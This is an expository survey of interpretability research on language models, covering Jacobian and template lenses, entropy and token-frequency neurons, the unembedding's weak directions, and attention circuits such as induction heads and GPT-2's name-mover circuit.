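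They also tested whether such words influence the answer when the model doesn't write them. Each token has a J-lens vector, its row of $W_U J_l$, and the test swaps an activation's components along two of these vectors. When the question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has, swapping *spider* for *ant* changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unwritten intermediate step, these swaps produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

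On the Mars prompt, the J-lens lists *color*, then *Mars*, then *red*. The logit lens gives fragments such as *vah* and *valea* below layer 58 and shows *Mars* and *red* above it. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues measured how often each lens ranked a known intermediate concept near the top on six sets of prompts. The J-lens did best on all six, although its lead over the logit lens was modest on two. The two lenses increasingly agree from about layer 62, so most of the J-lens's additional recovery comes from layers 38 to 58, about a fifth of the network's depth.

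Through most of the network, the J-lens predicts the next token less well than the other two lenses. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues consider this an advantage, since they want to see intermediate concepts. They acknowledge that some middle-layer readouts don't make sense to a person, but they didn't count how many do, so there is no figure to compare with the GPT-2 coherence rates.

It is also unclear whether the first third of the network contains nameable concepts that the lens misses. At those depths, the J-lens vectors of the whole vocabulary lie close to a small subspace, so the lens can distinguish little. But a test without the lens also found a change at around layer 38. The researchers replaced a country's input embedding with a blend of two countries' embeddings and measured how close the resulting activation was to each. In early layers the activation followed the proportions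 of the blend, but from about layer 38 it sat close to one country or the other. So the model itself does change at that depth, though earlier layers could still hold concepts in a form that an average linear map cannot translate.

The J-lens can also be applied to weights. For one attention head, it gives *colour*, *centre* and *neighbour* from the query weights, and *Australian* and *Canadian* from the value and output weights. On real text, this head attends from British spellings back to the names of Commonwealth countries. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues chose such examples to illustrate the method and don't report how many heads or neurons gain a coherent list of tokens.

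### What stays outside the lists

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors together can span the whole space. Enough of them could reconstruct any activation exactly, including the parts that have nothing to do with words. Measuring what the lens leaves out therefore requires a limit on how many vectors it may use.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues approximated each activation as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with positive weights. They kept adding vectors until another one improved the fit no more than a random direction would. The median number of vectors was about 25 in the middle layers and close to zero in the first third of the layers. At each layer's median, the J-lens vectors explained at most 10 per cent more of the activations' variance than the same number of random directions.

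The 25 tokens represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. After a model has read only *shark* in a list of animals, its readout already includes *whale*, *fish* and *ocean*. When the words in the list are unrelated, about six of the words already read appear somewhere in the middle layers at any one time, and only one or two appear in any single layer. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache likewise suggest that counting output tokens inflates the figure.

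A second estimate uses sparse-autoencoder features. The researchers projected each feature through the J-lens and measured the kurtosis of its token scores. They compared these values with those for random directions of matching covariance, a stricter baseline than the vectors of independent random entries used in the GPT-2 annotation study.

The share of features that pass this test peaks at about 15 per cent of the dictionary. This excludes "motor features", which have sharply peaked scores but mainly promote the immediate next word. The researchers classed a feature as motor if the actual next token was among its top ten J-lens tokens in more than 10 per cent of its strongest activations. A feature can therefore have an entirely readable token list and still not count towards the 15 per cent.

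Most features with low kurtosis track syntax or bookkeeping. One responds to the loop variable in a for-loop that counts down, another to the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and a third to section headings in academic papers. Their excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3, the normal distribution's value) is between 0.3 and 0.5, and their top tokens are unrelated to what activates them. In contrast, a feature for numerical limits has an excess kurtosis of 20.9, and its top tokens include the word *limit* in several languages. People can easily describe all of these features from the texts that activate them, whether or not the vocabulary readout helps.

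The 15 per cent figure depends on the dictionary, which had a million features at layer 50, and on using kurtosis as the criterion. Kurtosis and human judgement can differ here, as they can for GPT-2's neurons.

### Share of variance and share of function

Variance measures how much an activation moves along a direction, which can differ greatly from how much the direction affects the output. To test this, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues made vectors for many concepts. For each one, they recorded the activation just before the model's response to the prompt "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a sum of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

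The researchers asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, then swapped its choice for another using one part of the concept vectors at a time. Swapping the J-lens part brought the new word into the model's top five outputs in 59 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in only 5 per cent. Both parts were scaled to the same length, so the comparison measures each direction's effect per unit of length rather than its contribution at its natural size.

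A word-naming test also favours vectors defined by their effect on words. The result was similar for unspoken steps in two-step questions, where the J-lens part held 10 to 15 per cent of the variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as predicted in 61 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent, and holding the relevant J-lens components fixed reduced this to 6 per cent.

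Other functions depend much less on the J-lens components. In the same study, the model could break lines at the right width, use the correct tense and continue a Spanish passage without relying on the tokens that name the relevant property. The 90 per cent of variance outside the short lists therefore contributes to the model's behaviour, although the 10 per cent inside has a larger effect than its size would suggest. These percentages do not measure how much of the model's computation a reader can follow.

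### Fourteen tasks with the named directions removed

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues removed the J-lens components from Sonnet 4.5 and tested it on fourteen tasks to see which abilities need them. At each position, they set the activation's projection onto each of the ten most active J-lens vectors to zero. They spared the vectors for the model's top ten predicted tokens at that position, so that the ablation wouldn't simply block the next word. Light, medium and heavy versions of the ablation covered different ranges of layers.

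| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Scores stay at or near normal, even under heavy ablation | MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions); SQuAD (finding an answer in a passage); CoLA (judging whether a sentence is acceptable); sentiment; finding the odd one out |
| Scores fall well below those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5 | TriviaQA (open trivia questions); two-step questions; analogies; Caesar-cipher decoding; translation; summarising; writing sonnets |
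| Written reasoning reduces the damage | GSM8K (school maths problems), with steps written out and answered directly |

Heavy ablation brought accuracy on the two-step questions close to zero. Most next-token predictions on ordinary text changed much less, and the model's writing remained fluent. The predictions that did change often became more generic because the model had lost information such as the subject of a clinical paper.

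The researchers conclude that flexible reasoning depends on the J-lens components and more automatic processing does not. They suggest that writing out the steps of a maths problem helps because the model doesn't have to hold them internally. But MMLU and TriviaQA both test knowledge, and they fell on opposite sides of this division. In MMLU the model chooses an option, while in TriviaQA it produces the answer. Some of the damage could therefore come from interfering with words the model will need a few tokens later, which the exemption for current predictions doesn't protect.

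The tasks that survive evidently don't require the ten removed directions. They may still use weaker J-lens components, and for some of them the model may switch to a backup route when the usual one is gone.

### Concepts longer than one token

A J-lens list contains only single tokens, so *blackmail* appears as *black* and *photosynthesis* as *phot*. Averaging the scores of a word's tokens doesn't help. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues therefore built a template lens, which has a direction for each of about 12,700 common words, regardless of how many tokens each word has.

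For each word $w$, they had Claude write short passages that would naturally continue with the word and stop just before it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged the activations at the final position, giving $\mu_w$. The word's direction is then

$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu),$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance over all the passages and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the inversion stable. Subtracting the mean removes what the passages have in common, and the inverse covariance gives less weight to directions that vary a lot anyway. If activations followed a normal distribution, the result would approximate the average gradient of the probability that $w$ comes next, which is close to what the J-lens computes.

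On 126 questions whose unspoken intermediate step was one to four tokens long, the J-lens became much less accurate as the number of tokens increased, while the template lens stayed about equally accurate. Swapping the templates for *Tchaikovsky* and *Beethoven* changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German. Swapping the J-lens vectors for *tch* and *beeth* did not produce this change.

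The template lens shares some weaknesses with the tuned lens and sometimes jumps ahead to the answer. A few words appear near the top of many unrelated lists, so the researchers filtered them out by hand. Someone has to choose the vocabulary beforehand, and each word in it takes a few hundred runs of the model.

A more compute-intensive version, the oracle lens, has no fixed vocabulary. It uses one trained model to propose short phrases and another to turn each phrase into a direction like those of the template lens. Its output for Haiku 4.5 at a bug in some code included "delete keys while iterating", which describes the error better than separate tokens could. On average, its phrases account for 31 per cent of the activation variance in the model's own turns. This figure can't be compared directly with the J-lens's 10 per cent, because it applies to activations rescaled so that every direction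 varies equally.

### Open models and the choice of corpus

Anthropic's models are not open to outside researchers, so independent checks have to use other models. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language-model interpretability team, writes in the *External commentary* that he replicated the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. He considers it overwhelmingly supported that models store intermediate concepts in this way. But he doubts that every structural detail will carry over to other models, and he expects the lens to miss important things and produce many false positives.

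Nanda also explains why some concepts might never appear in the lens. When many circuits write and read a concept, it helps if they all use the same direction. But if only one circuit writes it and only one other reads it, the two can use a direction that no other circuit uses, and there is no reason to expect the lens to pick it up.

An independent code repository, *JLence*, reimplements the method for Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its Jacobians differ from directly measured changes by about 1 to 2 per cent. This agreement confirms the calculation but not the interpretation of the lists.

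He, Shen and colleagues (September 2026) present the most specific challenge to that interpretation in *Sparse Readout Prism*. They fitted Jacobian lenses to the same model using texts in different languages. At one layer of Ministral-3-8B, the English and Chinese lenses gave different top tokens for identical activations on every prompt. Lenses fitted on different texts in the same language gave different top tokens on at most 10 per cent of prompts at that layer. In Qwen3.5-9B, the English and German lenses differed on up to 87 per cent of prompts.

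To find out whether such lists still have something in common, He and colleagues broke the token scores into smaller parts. Their method, Sparse Readout Prism, trains a sparse autoencoder on the rows of the unembedding. It represents the row $w_v$ for token $v$ as

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,d_i + r_v,$$

where $\mu$ is the average row, the $d_i$ are feature directions shared by all tokens, the $z_{v,i}$ are mostly zero, and $r_v$ is what the features fail to reconstruct. Multiplying both sides by the vector that a lens passes to the unembedding splits the token's score into one contribution per feature, plus an offset and a residual.

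The logit lens on Qwen3.5-2B scores *bug* 20.37 higher than *insect* on a prompt about a programmer filing a report after a crash. The features account for 20.43 of this difference and the residual for −0.06, and the largest contributions come from features related to software defects. The token *bug* alone would not show whether it meant a defect or an insect. Across six models, the features gave the right sign, with an error of less than half the true difference, in 72 to 81 per cent of comparisons, which was 9 to 17 percentage points better than the best simpler method.

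Sparse Readout Prism doesn't change the vector that the lens produces, so it cannot recover anything the lens has missed. Its reconstructed unembedding can also give different predictions from the original. For the small Gemma-4-E2B model, the reconstruction captured most of the variance in the rows but gave the same top token in only 33 per cent of cases.

At one layer of Qwen3.5-9B, the same feature contributed most to the top tokens of the English and German lenses for 81 per cent of prompts. For English and Chinese lenses on Ministral, the figure was 78 per cent. Much of the difference between the lenses' outputs was therefore in which word they showed for similar content.

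The text used to fit a lens matters for claims about which language a model works in. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of "small", found the English word *big* in the J-lens, and suggested that the model in some sense thinks in English. When they swapped the English vectors for *big* and *bigger* with those for *long* and *longer*, the model's answer changed to the Chinese word for "long". This shows that those directions affect the answer, but a lens fitted on Chinese text might have labelled much the same directions with Chinese words.

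## How can a neuron change the prediction without favouring any token?

The last layer of GPT-2 contains neurons that write very large vectors into the residual stream but barely change any token's score relative to the others. They affect the prediction through the final normalisation. Researchers call them entropy neurons because they change the prediction's entropy, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the tokens. The Jacobian lens doesn't help with these neurons because there are no later layers for it to correct for.

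### One vector that shrinks every logit

After subtracting the average, the final normalisation divides by a standard deviation $s$ that is proportional to the length of the remaining vector. One can split this vector into two perpendicular parts: $r$, which the unembedding turns into logits, and $n$, which it maps to almost nothing. If we leave out the normalisation's learned shift and fold its learned scale into $W_U$, then

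$$\text{logits} \approx \frac{W_U\, r}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\lVert r\rVert^2 + \lVert n\rVert^2}{d}} .$$

An entropy neuron adds to $n$, which increases $s$ but leaves the numerator unchanged, so all the logits shrink by the same factor. Suppose $r$ has length 10 and $n$ starts at zero. If a neuron adds a vector of length 17.3 to $n$, the total length becomes 20, $s$ doubles and every logit halves. A vector of length 5 would raise $s$ by only 12 per cent, so a neuron needs a large output to have much effect this way.

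With three tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, halving the logits changes the tokens' probabilities from about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Loss if this token comes next | Halved logit | Probability | Loss if this token comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
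| A | 2 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| B | 1 | 0.24 | 1.41 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 1.18 |
| C | 0 | 0.09 | 2.41 | 0 | 0.19 | 1.68 |

The tokens stay in the same order, so a ranked list would not show the change. The entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02, where the maximum for three tokens is 1.10. The log-probability of A falls by 0.27 and that of C rises by 0.73, so the change helps when the model has been too sure of A. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, has the same effect. But the temperature is usually fixed for a whole text, whereas a neuron can change the scale by a different amount at each position.

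### The discovery in GPT-2 medium

Gurnee and colleagues examined neurons with large weights. Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights, so a weight that stays large probably does something useful. L23.945, a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium, has the 15th largest weights and the token scores that vary least.

Researchers fixed the activation of neuron L23.945 at a series of values and did the same with 20 random neurons from the last two layers. As L23.945's activation increased, the normalisation scale and the entropy rose sharply, while the rank of the correct next token hardly changed. The loss rose if the model had been underconfident and fell if it had been overconfident. The comparison group excluded the tenth of neurons with the largest weights, so weight size may explain some of the difference in normalisation scale, but it doesn't by itself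 explain why the ranking stayed nearly the same.

A second neuron, L22.2882 in the previous layer, writes in almost the opposite direction (cosine between the two output vectors: −0.886). Raising its activation lowered the scale and the entropy. GPT-2 small has a similar pair with a stronger effect.

In some cases, though, raising the activation of L23.945 lowered the entropy, and Gurnee and colleagues concluded that the true mechanism may be more complicated. One possible explanation is that the stream already has a negative component along the neuron's direction, which a neuron like L22.2882 could produce. If that component is −6, adding 4 brings it to −2, which makes the vector shorter and the logits larger. Gurnee and colleagues also pointed out that forcing a neuron to a chosen value doesn't show that the model uses it this way on ordinary text.

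### Separating the scale from the scores

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested the neurons at their natural activations. They picked six entropy neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 small and replaced each one's activation with its average. They measured the absolute change in loss twice, once normally (the total effect, TE) and once with the normalisation scale frozen at its original value (the direct effect, DE). The share of the effect that passes through the scale is then

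$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{DE}}{\mathrm{TE}} .$$

For 100 random neurons, the direct and total effects didn't differ significantly. For the entropy neurons they differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total. Stolfo and colleagues found broadly the same pattern in GPT-2 medium, two Pythia models, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B. LLaMA2 uses RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation that doesn't subtract the average but still divides by the size of the vector, and entropy neurons only need the division.

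If these neurons act through the division by the standard deviation, they should have no effect in a model without it. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, built such a model by fine-tuning GPT-2 medium while replacing the standard deviation in each normalisation with a constant, one normalisation at a time. The three strongest entropy neurons were the same before and after. Replacing the activation of any of them with its average raised the loss in the original model but had no effect in the fine-tuned one.

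That model was also overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the loss of the entropy neurons explains only part of this. Fine-tuning with the normalisation left in place also weakened the neurons but didn't disable them.

Freezing the scale is also a problem for readouts of other components. Researchers often estimate a component's direct effect by multiplying its output by the unembedding while holding the scale fixed. Baroni and colleagues found that, for attention heads in GPT-2 small, this estimate was off by an average of 49 per cent of the true direct effect. The error was zero in the version without normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues saw little difference for random neurons, probably because removing one neuron usually changes the length of the stream less than removing a whole head.

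### The effective null space

GPT-2's unembedding has room to give every direction a visible effect. Stolfo and colleagues used a singular value decomposition to find out whether it does. The decomposition writes the matrix as

$$W_U = U\,\Sigma\,V^{\top},$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions in the residual stream and the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$, the singular values, give the factor by which the unembedding stretches each one. In GPT-2 small, the singular values drop to almost zero at around the 755th. The last dozen or so directions form what they call an effective null space. A true null space would map to exactly zero, whereas this one still changes the logits slightly.

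The six entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Across the last layer, the neurons with the largest share of their output in the null space also depended most on the normalisation scale for their effect. Training has apparently kept a few directions that have almost no direct effect on token scores, and the model uses them to control its confidence.

The strongest directions are more likely to have a readable list of top tokens. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) lists the top tokens for the 30 strongest directions in three models. One direction in Gemma-2-2B favours words printed with the old long *s*, and the strongest in GPT-OSS-120B favours punctuation and words such as *the* and *and*. However, many of the lists for Qwen2.5-1.5B mix unrelated languages and subjects.

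### What the neurons do on repeated text

One of the six neurons, 11.2378, slightly raises the loss when GPT-2 small is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. Stolfo and colleagues give an example from a web page that misspells "mesotherapy" as "Mesotheraphy". After *Mes*, the model confidently but wrongly predicts *otherapy* as the next token. The neuron is active here and reduces the loss.

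Repeated text makes models especially confident. They continue it using induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Stolfo and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on 100 sequences, each consisting of 100 tokens of text followed by the same 100 tokens again. The entropy fell sharply once the repeat began. When they prevented neuron 11.2378 from exceeding its average activation from the first half, the entropy fell by up to a further 70 per cent. Limiting two of the other neurons slightly raised it, so entropy neurons don't all change entropy in the same direction.

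They then disabled three induction heads by making them attend only to the first token. Disabling the strongest head clearly reduced the activation of neuron 11.2378, and disabling all three brought it close to its level before the repeat. So the induction heads both copy the next token and activate a neuron that lowers the model's confidence in that copy.

### Entropy neurons in newer models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in five models, including Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They selected at most 2 in every 1,000 neurons of the last layer. In Llama-3-8B these neurons have smaller weights than most others, so the earlier method of starting from large weights could miss them. The size of the null space also depends on the cutoff used. Tighidet and colleagues counted 40 directions in GPT-2 small, where Stolfo and colleagues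 had used 12. In Llama-3-8B they counted 96 out of 4,096.

Researchers gave several language models prompts that contradict what the models had learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". An answer can copy the prompt (*Italy*), come from memory (*France*) or do neither. When the researchers replaced the entropy neurons' activations with averages, 6.2 per cent of the "neither" answers from Llama-3-8B became copies, compared with 0.2 per cent for random sets of neurons. The entropy-neuron figures for GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B were between 2 and 3.3 per cent. In Mistral-7B, none of the "neither" answers became copies, but 2.2 per cent of the answers from memory did. Over all prompts, no more than 1 per cent of answers changed category in any model.

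These changes are small, but scaling alone can't produce them. The models always output their top token, and dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which token is top. The neurons can't act through a later component either, because they are in the last layer. In Llama-3-8B, whose normalisation has no learned shift, the neurons must also have changed the logits of some leading tokens relative to each other.

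Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, often changes how confident the model is. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) finds that the entropy neurons before and after post-training largely overlap, and concludes that they can't explain the difference in confidence. But it selects these neurons using only their output weights, so the same neurons could still be more or less active after post-training.

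### How much the weak directions matter

A direction can hardly move the logits and still decide which token comes first. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, compares two ways of measuring a change in the logits. Let $\delta_t$ be the change in token $t$'s logit, $p_t$ its probability and $V$ the number of tokens. Then

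$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{t<t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2, \qquad F = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{t<t'}p_t\,p_{t'}(\delta_t-\delta_{t'})^2 .$$

$D$ measures how far the logits move and counts every pair of tokens equally. $F$ approximates how much the predicted probabilities change, and it counts a pair only to the extent that both tokens are likely. After "She poured the milk into the", *cup* and *glass* might each have a probability of one half. Raising one logit by 0.1 and lowering the other by 0.1 gives $D = 0.02$ and $F = 0.005$. The same change to two very unlikely tokens gives the same $D$ but an $F$ close to zero.

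Xu took the final residual stream of ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models and replaced its component along the weakest 5 per cent of directions with an average value. He held the normalisation scale fixed to exclude the effect of entropy neurons on it. These replacements moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. The weak directions account for a large share of the difference between the model's leading candidates.

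The effect varied widely between texts. The change in prediction was larger than for random changes in only 47 to 68 per cent of them, and a tenth of the texts accounted for most of the extra loss. The weakest 5 per cent of directions also includes more than the null space. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, it contains 205 directions, about twice as many as Tighidet and colleagues counted in the null space of Llama-3-8B, so some of the effect may come from directions that entropy neurons don't use.

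In earlier layers, the weak directions do more than support attention sinks, where heads attend to the first token by default. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B strings of 64 random tokens followed by the same tokens again. They swapped the components in the weakest 5 per cent of directions between strings, in four layers at a time, leaving the first token unchanged. Over a wide range of early and middle layers, this cut the model's accuracy at copying the repeated half to nearly zero. Swapping components in stronger directions left copying largely intact, though it did equal damage on ordinary text. The effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B.

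Tighidet and colleagues got slightly more copying when they removed entropy neurons, which seems to be the opposite result. But those neurons are in the last layer, after the copying has happened, whereas the swaps disturbed information that later layers still needed.

### Token-frequency neurons

A model can also become less confident by falling back on how common each token is in general. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that adjust the prediction in this way. If $f_t$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the training text, such a neuron adds roughly $c\,\log f_t$ to each logit, where $c$ depends on its activation. This multiplies the odds of token $a$ against token $b$ by

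$$\left(\frac{f_a}{f_b}\right)^{c}.$$

With $c = 0.1$, if one token is 1,000 times as common as another, its odds relative to the other token double. No single token gains much more than others of similar frequency.

"Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models" studies these neurons in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. The less confident this model is, the closer its predictions tend to be to the overall token frequencies. The paper identifies the neurons by replacing each activation with its average, then restoring only the part of the logits that follows log frequency. For some neurons, the restoration undid much of the change in loss caused by the replacement.

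One of them, 23.417, brings the prediction closer to the overall token frequencies when active, but it does so by promoting rare tokens and suppressing common ones. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this to the model predicting common tokens, on average, more often than their frequency warrants. The top of this neuron's token list would therefore tend to contain unrelated rare tokens, which a reader could easily mistake for noise.

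A token-frequency neuron, unlike an entropy neuron, acts directly on the logits, so its full set of scores shows its effect. The pattern covers the whole vocabulary, as it does for partition neurons. A researcher can find it by plotting all 50,000 or so scores against log frequency, but not by reading the first 30 tokens.

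## How do components control where attention goes?

An entropy neuron in the last layer changes how confident the prediction is. Like the toy neuron in the worked example, components in earlier layers can change which positions a later attention head copies from, and their token lists don't show this effect either.

### What the attention formula allows

A head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$, leaving normalisation aside. Suppose an earlier component adds a vector $\delta$ to the stream at position $i$, where the head forms its query. Each score then changes by $\delta^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j$, and after the softmax the ratio between the head's attention to two positions $j$ and $k$ becomes

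$$\frac{A'_{ij}}{A'_{ik}} = \frac{A_{ij}}{A_{ik}}\;\exp\!\big(\delta^{\top} W_{QK}\,(x_j - x_k)\big).$$

If $\delta$ raises the score of *Mary* by 3 more than the score of *John*, the head's attention to *Mary* relative to *John* becomes 20 times as large. The resulting change in the logits, through this head alone, is

$$W_U \sum_j \Delta A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

Here $\delta$ affects only the weights $\Delta A_{ij}$. The words come from the vectors $x_j$, so the same $\delta$ can produce *Mary* in one text and *Sarah* in another. The token list for $\delta$ consists of the largest entries of $W_U\,\delta$, which contains neither $W_{QK}$ nor the $x_j$. So a vector can have a large effect on attention whatever tokens are on its list.

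A component can also write at the earlier position, where heads in later layers form their keys. Adding a vector $\varepsilon$ at position $j$ changes the attention score between $j$ and every later position $i$ by $x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\,\varepsilon$. The token list for $\varepsilon$ shows what might come directly after $j$, but $\varepsilon$ may affect attention hundreds of tokens later.

### The induction circuit

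The best-known circuit of this kind links two heads through a key. Elhage and colleagues described it in a two-layer model with attention and no MLPs. Suppose a text mentions *Aunt Sally* and later reaches *Aunt* again:

1. At *Sally*, a head in the first layer attends to the previous token and copies information about *Aunt* into the stream.
2. At the second *Aunt*, a head in the second layer, the induction head, forms a query from the current token.
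3. The key at *Sally* contains the copied information about *Aunt*. It matches the query, so the induction head attends to *Sally*.
4. The induction head's OV circuit copies *Sally*, which raises its score as the next token.

The part of the attention score that does the matching is

$$e^{\top}\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\; W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\; e',$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the current token and $e'$ that of the token just before the attended one. For the circuit to work, this should be large when the two tokens are the same. Elhage and colleagues checked this with eigenvalues, which are positive when a matrix tends to map a combination of tokens back to itself. For the induction heads in their model, the eigenvalues were overwhelmingly positive both for this matching term and for the OV table.

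The previous-token head's OV table lists the tokens that become more likely after *Sally* when the head attends to *Aunt*, but the circuit doesn't use those scores. Even if *Aunt* ranked first, the list would only suggest that the model tends to write *Aunt* after *Sally*, which isn't what the head contributes here.

The induction head's OV table correctly shows copying, but so do the tables of many other heads. Elhage and colleagues classed 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads, although that model has no earlier head to supply the key an induction head needs. The plain QK table doesn't identify an induction head either, because it compares the second *Aunt* with *Sally*, whereas the match depends on the token before *Sally*.

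Researchers therefore identify induction heads by their behaviour. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), a follow-up from the same group, defines an induction head as one that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of the token it attends to. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, looked for such heads in GPT-2 small using strings of 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 tokens. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 (layer 5, head 5 and layer 6, head 9) were among the five that attended most strongly to the token after the earlier occurrence.

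*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes concept-level induction heads, which attend to the end of a multi-token word and copy the whole word rather than a single token. Models rely on these heads for tasks such as translating single words. When the researchers removed the token-level induction heads, the models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

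### How GPT-2 small chooses between two names

Wang and colleagues traced a larger circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the correct name, *Mary*. The model gives the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name, here *John*, in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and the average difference between the two logits is 3.56. The heads at the end of the circuit have clear token lists, but the heads that control where they attend don't.

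Three heads near the end of the network, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, write the answer. Wang and colleagues call them name movers. To test what these heads copy, they took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP block, passed it through each head's OV circuit and projected the result into the vocabulary. The name was among the top five tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. In the actual sentences, the name movers put 59 per cent of their attention on *Mary* on average, and the more a head attends to a name, the more it raises that name's score.

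But the name movers' OV circuits would copy *John* just as readily. Wang and colleagues used path patching to find out what directs the name movers' attention to *Mary*. They replaced one earlier head's contribution at a time to the name movers' queries with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names, keeping the other heads' contributions fixed. Heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 had a large effect. When they patched all four at once, the name movers attended more to the first *John* and less to *Mary*. They named these the S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject, *John*.

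Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, ran a similar copying test on both groups of heads, counting only cases where the attended token came first in the projected list. Name mover 9.9 scored 100 per cent and the inhibition heads scored zero. The inhibition heads' lists may still be coherent in some other way, which this test doesn't measure.

The S-inhibition heads mainly act by reducing the name movers' attention to *John*. They also have some direct effect in favour of *Mary*, which showed up when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers. The main effect can easily be mistaken for a direct one. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer from GPT-5 that describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit at the final position. Other heads in GPT-2 small do lower a name's score directly, and Wang and colleagues call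 them negative name movers. When the researchers reversed the sign of these heads' OV circuits, the copying score was 98 per cent, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

Knocking out the name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5 per cent, because other heads took over the copying. Someone who ablated only the name movers could therefore have concluded that they hardly matter.

### Separating position from name

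The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from the word *John*, or away from the position where *John* first appeared. To separate these two effects, Wang and colleagues ran the model on altered sentences and copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs into the original run. Replacing both names with random ones preserved the position signal but removed the original name. Swapping the first two names reversed the position signal but left *John* as the repeated name. They also made *Mary* the repeated name, and combined these changes to get all six cases in the table.

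| Name signal | Logit difference, original position signal | Logit difference, reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A positive number means that the model prefers *Mary*. When the signals conflict, position wins. With the right position and the wrong name, the model still prefers *Mary* by 1.77, but with the right name and the wrong position it prefers *John* by 0.99. Wang and colleagues summarise the results with a simple formula,

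$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}},$$

where $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1, 0 or −1 for the original, random or reversed name. The average error is 7 per cent of the original logit difference. So the larger part of what these heads send has no word that could appear in a list.

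The position signal seems to be relative. Giving the sentences a longer opening while keeping the two occurrences of *John* the same distance apart left the logit difference almost unchanged at 3.57.

The signal comes from two kinds of earlier head that are active at the second *John*. Duplicate-token heads attend to the first *John*, and induction heads attend to the token after it. When Wang and colleagues changed the position information in these heads' outputs, the logit difference fell at least 88 per cent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. Induction heads usually help to predict the next token, but in this circuit later heads use their output to locate a word. An OV table that shows copying describes only the first use.

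The circuit relies on detecting a repeated name, so repeating the other name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues added "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence, and the model rated the wrong name more likely than the right one in 23.4 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. Mentioning *John* a third time instead lowered the error rate to 0.4 per cent.

The circuit on its own reproduces 87 per cent of the model's average logit difference, but it is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for combinations of heads to remove and found some whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently. They also left the MLPs in place throughout, and the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

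### Channels between heads

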